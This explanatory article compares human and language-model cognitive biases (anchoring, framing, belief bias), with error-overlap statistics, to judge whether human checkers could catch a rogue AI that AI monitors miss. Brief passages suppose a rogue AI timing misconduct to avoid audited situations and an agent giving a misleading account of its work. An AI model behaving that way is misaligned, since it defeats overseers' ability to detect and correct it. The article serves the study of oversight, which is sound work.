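# Do language models fail like people? Shared human biases, machine-only failures, and catching a rogue AI

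## What it means for a person and a model to fail in the same way

Comparing human and machine error means asking whether AI systems go wrong where people do, and for the same reasons. Psychologists and computer scientists have made this comparison in areas including pictures, medical diagnosis and everyday reasoning. It also matters for AI safety, where a checker is a person or an AI whose task is to notice that another AI is misbehaving. The comparison bears on whether a human checker would notice a rogue AI (one pursuing aims that its operators did not intend and would stop if they knew) after AI checkers had passed its work as normal.

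A human checker's accuracy doesn't show whether they miss the same things as a model. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) make this point in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* about hospitals that use an AI model as a second reader of a doctor's cases. Two models can both be 90% accurate while one fails exactly where the doctors fail and the other catches what the doctors miss. Only the latter is worth having as a second reader. The same applies to checking AI, where oversight today "bottoms out in human judgement", as Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. On safety tasks, they found that people's misses overlapped with a model's, but less than two models' misses overlapped with each other.

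### Two expectations

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given the beginning of a sentence, it assigns a probability to each possible continuation, and training adjusts its internal numbers so that those probabilities fit real text better. Developers then train it further, using human feedback and other methods, so that it answers questions instead of just continuing the text. The model processes text in units called tokens, which are often only part of a word. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem at length in writing before it answers.

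Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, which is one reason to expect them to make human errors, including cognitive biases. A cognitive bias is a systematic human departure from a stated standard of good judgement. For example, a patient may accept an operation with a 90% survival rate, then refuse the same operation when told it has a 10% death rate.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested which stage of training such biases come from. They took two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and finetuned each on the example instructions and answers originally used for the other. They repeated the training with three random seeds and scored the resulting models on 32 biases. Models that shared pretraining, the original text-prediction stage, had more similar bias profiles than models that shared finetuning examples. This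 traces most of the bias to pretraining, but it doesn't prove that human writing is the source, because OLMo and T5 differ in design as well as in the text they learned from.

Models can also pick up human errors from human ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people give answers a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and training makes answers like the approved ones more likely. A hurried rater will approve some answers that look good but aren't, and training then passes the rater's misjudgement on to the model.

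The opposite expectation is that a model's errors will be unlike ours, because models and people are so different. A doctor's mistakes depend on fatigue and on which diagnoses came up last week. Amoei and colleagues note that language models invent references and can change their answer when the same clinical facts are reordered. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that human errors cluster at the edges of what a person knows and often come with an admission of ignorance, whereas a model may be as likely to get calculus wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats, and is equally confident about both. They were writing about the models of early 2025, and they acknowledged that some of the oddity is familiar, since small changes in wording affect opinion polls as well as a model's answers.

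A shared failure is an error that both people and models make. A machine-only failure is an error that models make but people rarely make when given the same material and enough time. If AI checkers miss a rogue AI because of a machine-only failure, a person has a good chance of catching it, but a person may add very little if the failure is shared.

### Same direction, same items, same cause

The claim that people and models "make the same mistake" can mean that they err in the same direction, on the same items, or for the same reason. Evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

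Direction is the easiest to test. An experimenter gives a judge a neutral version of a question and a version with something added that ought not to matter, then looks at which way the answers shift. Models don't always shift the way people do. For example, people tend to overvalue a sure thing against a gamble, which is called the certainty effect. Itzhak and colleagues report a certainty effect score of 0.17 for the fully trained T5 and −0.13 for OLMo, where positive numbers mean the human pattern and negative numbers mean its reverse.

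The item question is whether the model gets the same cases wrong as people do. A finer version, which *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) measures separately, is whether a person and a model who both miss an item also give the same wrong answer. For example, both may fail to recognise a blurred photograph of a dog, but one answers "cat" and the other "chair". In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026), people and models often made different types of mistakes even on the digit-recall trials that both failed. Under one way of setting the models up, 87% of their wrong answers still had the right number of digits, against 55% of people's. The finer version doesn't apply when the only possible verdicts are "misbehaving" and "fine", since two judges who are both wrong must have given the same answer.

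Cause is the hardest of the three, because researchers can change one part of a model to see what happens but can't do that with a person. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenes to complete. People and models both do well when soup sits on a stove, Ali turns the stove on, and the soup gets warmer. Both do badly when the soup is moved to the table and should get colder. Across the kinds of scene in the test, difficulty for people had a correlation of 0.89 with difficulty for the best-matching model, gemma-4-12b.

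Studdiford and Lupyan then looked inside the models for neurons that responded to the particular objects in a scene and neurons that responded to its abstract structure. They disturbed each kind and measured how far the models' answers drifted from people's. The object neurons accounted for most of the similarity between the models' answers and people's. From this they conclude that people also rely heavily on pattern matching. The experiment supports that conclusion directly for the models, but only by inference for people, because their answers were similar. The similarity was also weaker in stronger models. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 scored 90% and 87%, compared with 71% for people and 61% for gemma-4-12b, and matched people's answers less well than gemma-4-12b did.

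A person and a model can have the same bias and still make mistakes on different items. Suppose that each of ten records of an AI agent's work contains one act of misconduct, and a person and a model each catch all ten. When a confident summary saying the work went to plan is added to the top of every record, each of them passes three records as clean. Their measured bias is the same in direction and size. But suppose the summary sways the person only on long records, where attention has flagged by the last page, and sways the model where it echoes the wording of the agent's instructions. If the person misses records 2, 5 and 9 and the model misses 1, 6 and 7, together they still catch all ten. If both miss 2, 5 and 9, together they catch seven, the same number as either would alone.

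When a person and a model check the same cases, the most important question is whether they miss the same ones, because the pair fails only on cases that both miss. Amoei and colleagues warn about this with anchoring, the pull of a first impression or an irrelevant number. Doctors and language models both show anchoring, but giving their errors the same name does not prove that they miss the same patients. The causes of the errors still matter when nobody can count the overlap. Few cases of rogue behaviour have been confirmed, so a forecast about a new kind of case has to rest partly on why each checker goes wrong.

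### Measuring the overlap

Two statistics measure how often a person and a model fail on the same items. Both start from a list of items that two judges have each answered, with every answer marked right or wrong.

Error consistency, written κ (kappa), is an older measure of agreement between raters that Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, brought to the comparison of people and machines. They applied it to whether each answer was correct, ignoring what the answer was:

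κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here means both judges are right or both are wrong. Expected agreement is how often that would happen if they had the same accuracies but made their errors independently. A κ of 1 means they are right and wrong on exactly the same items, and a κ of 0 means their errors overlap no more than they would by chance. A κ below 0 means they tend to miss different items.

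Error correlation, written φ (phi), looks at the misses. With p as one judge's miss rate and q as the other's:

φ = (joint miss rate − product of miss rates) / √(p(1−p)q(1−q))

Suppose a person is right on 80% of items and a model on 90%, and both are wrong on 5%. Out of 100 items:

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| Person wrong | 15 | 5 | 20 |
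| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 75 + 5 = 80 items, so observed agreement is 0.80. Independent judges would both be right on 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of items and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so expected agreement is 0.74. κ is therefore (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) = 0.06 / 0.26, or about 0.23. For φ, the joint miss rate is 0.05 and the product of the miss rates is 0.02. The denominator is √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.12, so φ = (0.05 − 0.02) / 0.12 = 0.25.

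The table shows how this affects checking. Of the ten items the model misses, this person catches five, while a person whose errors were unrelated to the model's would catch eight. Shi and colleagues call the 0.03 in the numerator of the φ formula the excess joint error. It reduces the share of items on which the person could have corrected the model by the same amount.

Geirhos and colleagues tested people and image-recognition networks on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. The average κ was 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between a person and a standard network. The researchers took the low value as a sign that people and networks use different strategies. A high value would not prove that they use the same strategy, because different methods can give the same results. For example, quicksort and mergesort, two methods of putting a list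 in order, always produce the same output by different steps.

Two judges' errors can overlap without a common cause, because some items are hard for everybody. Suppose that half of a set of items is so easy that neither judge ever misses one, and that each judge independently misses 40% of the other half. Each then misses 20% overall, both miss 8%, and φ is 0.25, the same as in the table. Amoei and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment that found this effect in software. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 independently written versions of a program through a million tests each, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. We should therefore expect a modest positive φ between a person and a model, and it is not by itself a sign that the model has inherited anything.

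κ has traps of its own, which Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, set out. When two judges have the same accuracy, κ has a neat meaning: it equals the share of items on which one judge would have to copy the other's result, answering independently the rest of the time, to produce the overlap. When the accuracies differ, the reading blurs and κ has a ceiling below 1. In the table above, κ could not pass 0.62 even if the person had missed every item that the model missed. If exactly one judge is perfect, κ is 0 whatever the other one does. A gap in accuracy can thus pass for a difference in kind, which is a particular danger when a very strong model stands next to an ordinary person.

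Small samples also make κ imprecise. Klein and colleagues calculate that even with 400 items, the 95% confidence interval around κ spans about 0.2, roughly the gap between people and machines in some well-known image tests. The useful sample is smaller still for checkers, because only records that contain misbehaviour show whether two checkers would both miss it, while κ and φ also count false alarms.

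A low φ also does not mean that there are few shared misses. Amoei and colleagues describe an imaginary hospital with 1,000 cases, where only the doctor errs on 8%, only the model errs on 6%, and both err on 1.5%. By the formula above, φ is only about 0.10. Yet independent errors would coincide on 0.71% of cases, so the doctor and the model miss the same patient about twice as often as they would by chance. The 95% interval around the 1.5% runs from 0.9% to 2.5%.

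They suggest that a hospital reject a tool if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the rate expected from independence, and treat the audit as too small if the interval includes 1.2. At these error rates, a doctor and a model whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits of 1,000 cases and 60% of audits of 20,000. Rogue behaviour will probably provide far fewer examples than that, and a rogue AI that can choose when to act could do so in a situation unlike any of them.

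## Anchoring and framing: irrelevant numbers and changes of wording

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to move toward a number they saw earlier, even when that number has nothing to do with the question. Framing is the change in people's choices when the same facts are worded differently, such as when an operation's survival rate is given instead of its death rate. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated both effects in people, and researchers have since tested language models with the same questions and many new ones. Anchoring usually shifts models' estimates in the same direction as people's. The results for framing depend on the test. Some models follow the human pattern, some ignore the change of wording, and some move the opposite way.

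### The wheel of fortune and the disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman published the anchoring experiment in 1974, in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant, and it stopped at 10 for some people and at 65 for others. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

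Psychologists measure the strength of anchoring with an anchoring index, which divides the gap between the two median estimates by the gap between the two anchors. For the wheel experiment, it is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect, and 1 means the estimates differed by as much as the anchors did. The usual range in human studies is 0.4 to 0.6, according to *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025).

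The disease problem comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). An outbreak threatens to kill 600 people, and participants choose between two programmes. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of this group, 72% chose the certain programme. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. The programmes were the same, but only 22% of this group chose the certain one. People tend to avoid a gamble when thinking about gains and accept it when thinking about losses.

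### Turning the experiments into prompts

To test a model, researchers write two prompts that differ only in the anchor or the wording. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) did this with the roulette wheel. One prompt tells the model that the wheel landed on 10, asks whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations is larger or smaller than 10, and then asks for a best guess. The other prompt replaces 10 with 65. The researcher can calculate the model's average guess without sampling any answers, by weighting each answer from 0% to 100% by the probability the model assigns to it. The anchoring effect is the difference between the two averages. On five new questions with the same two anchors, the typical gap across six small, older models was about 7 percentage points, compared with 20 for people on the original question.

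*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a question about money that Kahneman and Tversky had designed to show the same reversal as the disease problem. In one scenario, the model starts with 1,000 dollars and chooses between a sure gain of 500 and an even chance of gaining 1,000. In the other, it starts with 2,000 dollars and chooses between a sure loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000. Both scenarios offer the same choice between ending with 1,500 dollars for certain and an even chance of ending with 1,000 or 2,000. Most people take the sure option in the first scenario and gamble in the second. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so in all 100 runs, even though each prompt contained both scenarios. Llama 3 70B took the sure option in both scenarios in all 100 runs.

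### Two large surveys

Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 models on eight biases. They worked with psychologists to write 220 short decision scenarios with blanks for details such as jobs, tools and numbers. They filled in each one in 25 ways to make 5,500 scenarios, then posed each of these at five levels of detail. The models produced more than 2.8 million responses.

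One anchoring question mentions that 130,000 people travelled on Florida's interstates last year, then asks how many people live in Florida. An answer in the hundreds of thousands counts as biased, because the state has more than 20 million residents. A framing question offers a choice between a surgeon with an 11% death rate and one with an 83% success rate. Choosing the second surgeon counts as biased, because the first succeeds 89% of the time.

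Averaged over the eight biases, the models' rate of biased answers ranged from 17.8% (o4-mini) to 57.3% (Qwen2.5-0.5B). The rates ranged from 19% to 51% for anchoring and varied far more for framing, with o4-mini at 6% and Qwen2.5-1.5B at 87%. Models with more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, generally did better, and more than half of that improvement came between 0.5 billion and 32 billion parameters.

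These percentages count biased answers but don't measure how much an anchor or frame changed them, because the scenarios have no neutral version for comparison. A model that doesn't know Florida's population might have guessed far too low without reading about the interstates, and it would still count as anchored. The surgeon question also requires subtraction, so a small model may choose the wrong surgeon because of an arithmetic mistake. Some of the larger models' advantage therefore probably comes from better knowledge and arithmetic, not greater resistance to anchors and frames.

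Bini and colleagues compared models' answers with those that most people give. They put 16 questions from the psychology literature to 12 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, released between 2022 and 2024, and repeated each question 100 times. They sorted every answer as rational, human-like or neither. Six questions were about preferences, such as whether to take a gamble. An answer to these was rational if it fit expected utility theory, the standard economic account of consistent choice under risk. The other ten were about beliefs, such as how likely an event is, and a rational answer was one that reasoned correctly about probability.

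Larger and newer models gave more human-like answers to preference questions and more rational answers to belief questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly human-like answers to five of the six preference questions and mostly rational answers to all ten belief questions. Its predecessor, Gemini 1.0 Pro, answered only two of the ten belief questions correctly. Even the largest models disagreed on anchoring, which was one of the belief questions. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the rational answer every time, while Llama 3 70B gave the human-like answer every time and Claude 3 Opus gave it in 57% of runs.

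Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback makes models' preferences more human, while more data and computing power help models find the statistically correct answer. They did not test this explanation. They also tested most of the biases with a single question each, and repeating a question 100 times shows only how consistently a model answers it.

### Have the models read the experiments?

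The wheel and the disease problem are among the best-known experiments in psychology, so descriptions of both probably appear in the training data of any model trained on a large share of the internet. Such a model might give the textbook human answer, or the correct one, without being affected by the number or the wording. This matters for anyone using models as checkers, because a model that had only learned the human answer from a textbook would share the human failure on textbook questions but might not on unfamiliar material.

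Bini and colleagues tried to correct the models on three questions about gambles by giving them a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper on how people choose under risk and telling them to avoid the mistakes it described. Rational answers fell by about 29% and human-like answers rose by about 20%, which suggests that reading about a bias can produce it. A single sentence telling the model to think of itself as a rational investor worked better, though it raised rational answers by only 4.3% on questions about preferences and 3.3% on those about beliefs.

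Their finding about beliefs also holds to some extent on material that no model could have memorised. They simulated hundreds of new series of numbers and asked six models to forecast the next values. People given this task usually overestimate how far a high value will persist, and the three smaller models did the same. The three larger models were close to the truth one step ahead but also overestimated persistence five steps ahead.

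Models also show anchoring on new questions, where memory of the original experiment can't explain it. Valencia-Clavijo left the original wheel question out of the totals because the models might have seen it, and instead asked about other groups of countries, such as Asian or French-speaking members of the United Nations. The anchor pairs ranged from 15 and 70 to 35 and 90, and higher anchors still raised most estimates. Huang and colleagues used the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and human annotators to write 100 new questions, and checked that the models did not already know the answers. By their criteria, anchoring appeared on 22% to 61% of the questions, depending on the model.

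### Thirty vignettes and longer reasoning

Many psychologists attribute anchoring and framing to quick, intuitive judgement, which slower deliberation can sometimes correct. If longer reasoning does the same for a reasoning model, it should reduce these biases. Kraishan (2026) tested this prediction in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, using 30 short decision scenarios covering six biases.

The vignettes came from the benchmark that Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) built for *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*. Besides anchoring and framing, they covered four other biases:

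- loss aversion, or giving a loss more weight than an equal gain
- escalation of commitment, or sticking with a failing plan because of what one has already put into it
- availability, or judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind
- confirmation bias, or favouring evidence for what one already believes

Each bias had five vignettes, each with a control version and a version with the biasing feature added. The models answered on a 7- or 11-point scale.

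Kraishan tested seven models from four families, chosen so that each reasoning model could be compared with a closely related model that answered without extended reasoning, or with itself with reasoning switched off. The reasoning models ran with limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens, except for two that could not run at 0. The study collected ten answers for every combination, for a total of 12,350 calls.

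The bias score for a vignette is:

s = k × (μT − μC) / (n − 1)

Here μT is the average option chosen in the biased version, μC is the average in the control version, and n is the number of options. The value of k is +1 if the human bias would raise the answer and −1 if it would lower it. If a model's average choice on an 11-point scale is 5.0 without an anchor and 6.6 with a high one, its score is 1.6 / 10, or 0.16. A positive score means the model moved the way people do, a negative score means it moved the opposite way, and 0 means the added feature made no difference.

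| Bias | Mean score | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | +0.111 to +0.215 | Human direction |
| Framing | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 | Opposite direction |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | −0.914 to +0.031 | Opposite in all seven models, but not established |
| Confirmation bias | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 | Opposite in all seven models, but not established |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 | Opposite in all seven models, but not established |
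| Availability | −0.035 | −0.068 to +0.005 | No clear effect |

Anchoring was the only bias that ran in the human direction, and it did so in every model. Kraishan reports its size as d = 1.89, the average score divided by the spread of the scores. That figure is high because the scores were consistent, but the average shift was moderate, about 1.6 steps on an 11-point scale. Framing was just as consistent in the opposite direction, with d = −2.35.

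Reasoning didn't reduce the bias. Kraishan compared the size of the scores, ignoring their direction, and found that the reasoning models' scores were 0.031 larger on average than those of their non-reasoning counterparts, a difference small enough to be chance. Within each model, longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the size of the bias either. An instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering lowered the anchoring score on all five anchoring vignettes, but only by 0.015 on average, less than a tenth of the effect.

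The models did much less reasoning than the limits allowed. Claude Haiku 4.5 used an average of 620 tokens when allowed 8,192, and GPT-5.1 used about 118 at every setting above zero. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 used more, usually between 1,000 and 1,700 tokens, but they often did not follow the limits, and their reasoning could not be turned off for comparison. The study therefore shows that brief reasoning does not remove these biases, but it does not show whether much longer reasoning would.

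Two other studies did find less anchoring in reasoning models. In Huang and colleagues' tests, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest anchoring rates, at 22% and 25%. But GPT-4o, which does no extended reasoning, had a rate of 27%, and much smaller models anchored more than all three. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, also reported that reasoning models were less susceptible when haggling over prices. Both studies compared different models, which vary in much more than how much they reason. Kraishan's comparisons within Claude and GPT-5.1 are cleaner because they change only the reasoning.

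The biggest limitation of Kraishan's study is that it used only five vignettes for each bias. Repeating a vignette, or giving it to another model, provides more information about that vignette but little about how models would respond to other examples of the bias. Each statistical test therefore has only five independent observations, however many calls were made. Kraishan treats only the anchoring and framing results as established.

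The reversed framing effect also needs checking on other vignettes. Malberg and colleagues had found that models generally showed the human biases on the same benchmark. Kraishan suggests that the difference could come from the choice of vignettes, from averaging ten answers instead of scoring single ones, or from testing newer models. The reversal could also be a scoring error. The score depends on the benchmark's record of which way people would move and on its setting for whether the answer scale runs backwards in the biased version. An error in either would make every model appear to reverse.

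### Framing in medicine and moral advice

Framing has strongly affected models' answers to medical questions, in the same direction as it affects people's. In *Cognitive Biases and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Jonathan Wang and Donald Redelmeier gave GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro clinical cases and told them to answer as doctors. The models recommended surgery for lung cancer 75% of the time when given survival rates and 12% of the time when given the equivalent death rates. These models are much older than most of Kraishan's. The cases also closely follow a well-known experiment on doctors and patients, so the answers could partly reflect the models' training data.

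Some changes of wording affect models but not people. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, gave moral dilemmas to several models and to samples of people in the United States. Most of the models, unlike the people, leaned towards answering "no" however the question was worded. A model with this bias might answer "no" when a user asks whether to report a colleague and "no" again when the user asks whether to keep quiet, giving opposite advice. The researchers compared models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training was the likely source of the bias. Itzhak and colleagues traced other biases mostly to pretraining.

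In Knipper and colleagues' survey, models trained to reason resisted framing better than similar models without that training. QwQ-32B chose the biased answer 18% of the time, compared with 40% for Qwen2.5-32B. This result and Kraishan's reversal could both be correct, because a survey that counts only human-like mistakes would miss a model whose answers still depend on the wording but shift in the opposite direction. Detecting that shift requires comparing answers to both versions of the question.

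### When the number is a reasonable clue

Moving an answer towards an anchor is not always a mistake. If someone asks whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, a listener who has no idea may reasonably suppose that the speaker chose a number near the truth. In *Cognitive Bias in Large Language Models*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) argues for caution about calling models biased, because some apparent biases can be explained as reasonable behaviour. Thorstad also accepts that some of the biases are real and worth correcting.

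The objection applies to several of the studies above. Malberg and colleagues' anchoring prompts ask the model to compare its estimate with a given number before answering, as in the fjord question, so part of the shift that Kraishan measured could be a sensible response to a hint. The objection also applies to Takenami and colleagues' simulations, because a seller's opening price carries some information about what they will accept. In these simulations, one model was told to open with a high price when selling products to another. With GPT-4o on both sides, this raised the final price well above the most the buyer was supposed to accept, and warning the buyer about the tactic recovered only a little of the loss.

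Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, presented anchors as expert opinions. GPT-4 and GPT-4o still followed these hints when told to ignore them or to reason step by step. Giving the model hints from more than one side did help. On one question, GPT-4's average answer was 10.00 without a hint, 13.52 with one hint, 8.73 with a different one, and 10.07 with both. A sensible person would also give weight to an expert's opinion and settle somewhere in between when two experts disagreed.

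The objection does not apply to a number that is obviously random. The people in the wheel experiment had watched the wheel spin, so they could see that its number had nothing to do with the United Nations. Huang and colleagues gave models both kinds of anchor. For 60 of their questions, the model first had to say whether the answer was higher or lower than a given number. The other 40 questions each followed an irrelevant remark. For example, a question about a pelican's weight came after a remark that a slot machine had stopped on 114.

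GPT-4o showed anchoring on 37% of the comparison questions and 13% of the slot-machine questions, and Qwen3 on 33% and 5%. The smallest models had the opposite pattern. Llama-3.2-1B, for example, showed anchoring on 48% of the comparison questions and 68% of the slot-machine questions. These percentages are only roughly comparable because the researchers used a different threshold for each type of question. They also counted any large shift as anchoring, including shifts away from the number. Still, strong models seem to respond mostly to numbers that could be clues, while weak models seem to respond to any number.

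### How an anchor changes the answer inside a model

Psychologists have offered more than one explanation of anchoring in people. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and adjust too little. Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed in 1997 that when people consider whether the answer might equal the anchor, they think of facts that fit that possibility, and these facts then shape their estimate.

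Researchers can trace the effect directly inside a model. A language model is a stack of layers, and the components in each layer pass their results to later ones through many connections. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) looked for the connections that carry an anchor's influence in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine options, including the correct answer, a low anchor and a high anchor. Each prompt began with a sentence about a slot machine that showed one of the anchors. In a control prompt, a string of X's replaced the number.

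In all four models, answers shifted towards the irrelevant number, though much less in the Llama models than in the Qwen models. This is anchoring, but the number was also one of the answer options, so a model could have taken it as a hint.

The researchers then measured how much each connection contributed to the change, using the gap between the model's score for the correct option and its score for the anchor. To check the result, they kept only the most important connections as they were in the control prompt and replaced everything else with its state from the anchored prompt. A small set of connections recovered most of the original gap. About two-thirds of the most important connections for low anchors were also important for high anchors, and the set found for one worked almost as well for the other. Anchoring in these models is therefore mostly a single process, in which a number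 in the prompt strengthens the matching answer whether the number is too high or too low.

Anchoring happens in different layers in different models. The important connections were concentrated in the earlier layers in Llama and in the middle and later layers in Qwen. Huang and colleagues had examined ten questions in a Llama model and also found that the anchor had its effect before the middle layers. Training a model to follow instructions also changes the process. When Owusu and colleagues compared each model with a version trained this way, the set of connections they had found in one version sometimes worked poorly in the other, especially for low anchors. The instruction-trained Qwen was also the most strongly anchored of the four models.

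In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce biases by changing a model's internal state while it answered. They compared the model's activity on prompts that encouraged a mental shortcut with its activity on prompts that warned against it, and found a consistent difference. Pushing the activity away from the biased state reduced biased answers by 26% to 32%, but doing this for judgement biases, which include anchoring, also made Qwen up to 19 percentage points worse at other tasks. The difference in activity may partly reflect the instruction to trust or distrust a shortcut rather than the bias itself.

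The process in the models somewhat resembles Strack and Mussweiler's account of people, since in both cases the anchor strengthens whatever agrees with it. But, as with Studdiford and Lupyan's experiment, there is direct evidence about the cause only for the models. Kraishan's finding that reasoning did not help also does little to distinguish people from models, because people remained anchored even when Tversky and Kahneman paid them to be accurate.

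### Whether people and models are anchored on the same questions

None of these studies measured whether people and models are misled by the same questions. The surveys either compared models with the usual human answer or had no human comparison, so they provide no basis for calculating error consistency or error correlation between a person and a model.

According to Owusu and colleagues, an earlier study by Owusu and Feldman found that models with low confidence in their answers were easily anchored even when those answers were right, while confident models resisted anchors even when they were wrong. If people are also most easily anchored when they are unsure, people and models would tend to be anchored on the same questions when both find them difficult. When only one of them knows about a subject, the other would tend to be anchored alone. Owusu and colleagues took their questions from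 a collection of people's anchored estimates from 96 studies, so researchers could run a first test with existing data by comparing how far anchors pulled people and models on each question.

Anchoring can also make two checkers miss the same cases, even if they would have missed different ones working alone. Suppose an AI checker gives a record a suspicion score of 2 out of 100 and passes both to a person. The 2 is now an anchor for the person. If the AI checker is usually right, the score is also a reasonable clue, which makes it hard to ignore in the rare case where the checker is wrong. Showing the person the score only after they have judged the record would avoid this.

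## Belief bias: judging an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true rather than by whether it follows from the premises. It is one of several content effects, in which a problem's subject matter changes how well people handle its logic. Researchers found the same bias in the language models of 2022 to 2024. The strongest models now make almost no such mistakes on short formal arguments, but small models still make them. Subject matter also affects how people and many models reason about everyday events.

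### Valid and believable

Psychologists usually test belief bias with syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. Each statement relates two categories, as in "all dogs are animals" or "some pets are not dogs". A syllogism is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. Its conclusion is believable if it fits what people know about the world, whatever the premises.

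Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, give this example of an invalid syllogism with a believable conclusion:

> All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers.

All three statements are true, but the first two don't establish the third, because many things that need water aren't flowers. The mistake is easier to see when the same form of argument concludes that mice are insects because all insects need oxygen and so do mice. An argument can also be valid but have an unbelievable conclusion. If all mammals walk, which is false, and whales are mammals, then whales walk.

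Someone checking an AI agent's work could encounter the same flaw. Suppose the agent reports that every approved change passes the automated tests, that its own change passed them, and that the change was therefore approved. The conclusion sounds right because the checker expects changes to be approved, but the argument has the same form as the one about roses.

### Evans's four kinds of argument

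The standard experiment on belief bias is in Evans, Barston and Pollard's *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (1983). Earlier studies had reported the bias, but many had used badly worded problems or found only weak effects. Evans and colleagues gave 24 students four problems each. Every problem was a passage of about 80 words that contained two premises and was written like a news article, on a topic such as smoking or police dogs. The students had to assume the passage was true and say whether a given conclusion necessarily followed.

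One problem had a valid, believable conclusion, one had a conclusion that was neither, one had a conclusion that was valid but unbelievable, and one had a conclusion that was believable but invalid. In the last of these, the premises are that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive, and the conclusion is that some addictive things are not cigarettes. This sounds true but doesn't follow, because the premises could still hold if every addictive thing were an expensive cigarette. The premises do imply that some cigarettes are not addictive, which sounds false. The researchers checked their own judgments of what sounded true by asking a separate group of 32 people to rate the conclusions.

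They then ran two more experiments, and the table shows how often students accepted each kind of conclusion.

| | Valid, believable | Invalid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (24 students) | 92% | 92% | 46% | 8% |
| Experiment 2 (64 students) | 86% | 66% | 62% | 13% |
| Experiment 3 (32 students) | 91% | 67% | 53% | 6% |

In the first experiment, students accepted a believable conclusion equally often whether or not it followed from the premises. They were right 92% of the time when logic and belief agreed and 27% of the time when they conflicted. Logic still affected their judgments of unbelievable conclusions, which they accepted far more often when the argument was valid. Belief therefore had a larger effect on invalid arguments than on valid ones.

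The bias was milder in the later experiments but did not go away. In the second, the bias did not clearly depend on whether students read a full passage or only the premises, or on whether they had to explain themselves. In the third, students still accepted two-thirds of the invalid but believable conclusions, even though the instructions stressed that they should say "yes" only if the conclusion followed logically.

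Evans and colleagues also recorded some students thinking aloud. Among those who talked only about the conclusion, 73% accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions, compared with 54% of those who reasoned from the premises to the conclusion. Attending to the conclusion seems to strengthen the bias, but students who reasoned from the premises showed it too. The students also did not divide neatly into logical and illogical people. In the third experiment, 9 of the 16 students who accepted one valid but unbelievable conclusion also accepted another, as did 8 of the 16 who rejected the first.

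### The first tests on language models

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, tested five models from the Chinchilla, PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5 families. They wrote new problems, so that the models could not have memorised them, and gave the same problems to people. On syllogisms, people and all five models were more accurate when logic and belief agreed. For both, the most common error was accepting a believable conclusion that did not follow.

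Even within each of the four kinds of argument, the problems that people found harder tended to be harder for the models. The models also tended to be less confident on problems that took people longer to answer.

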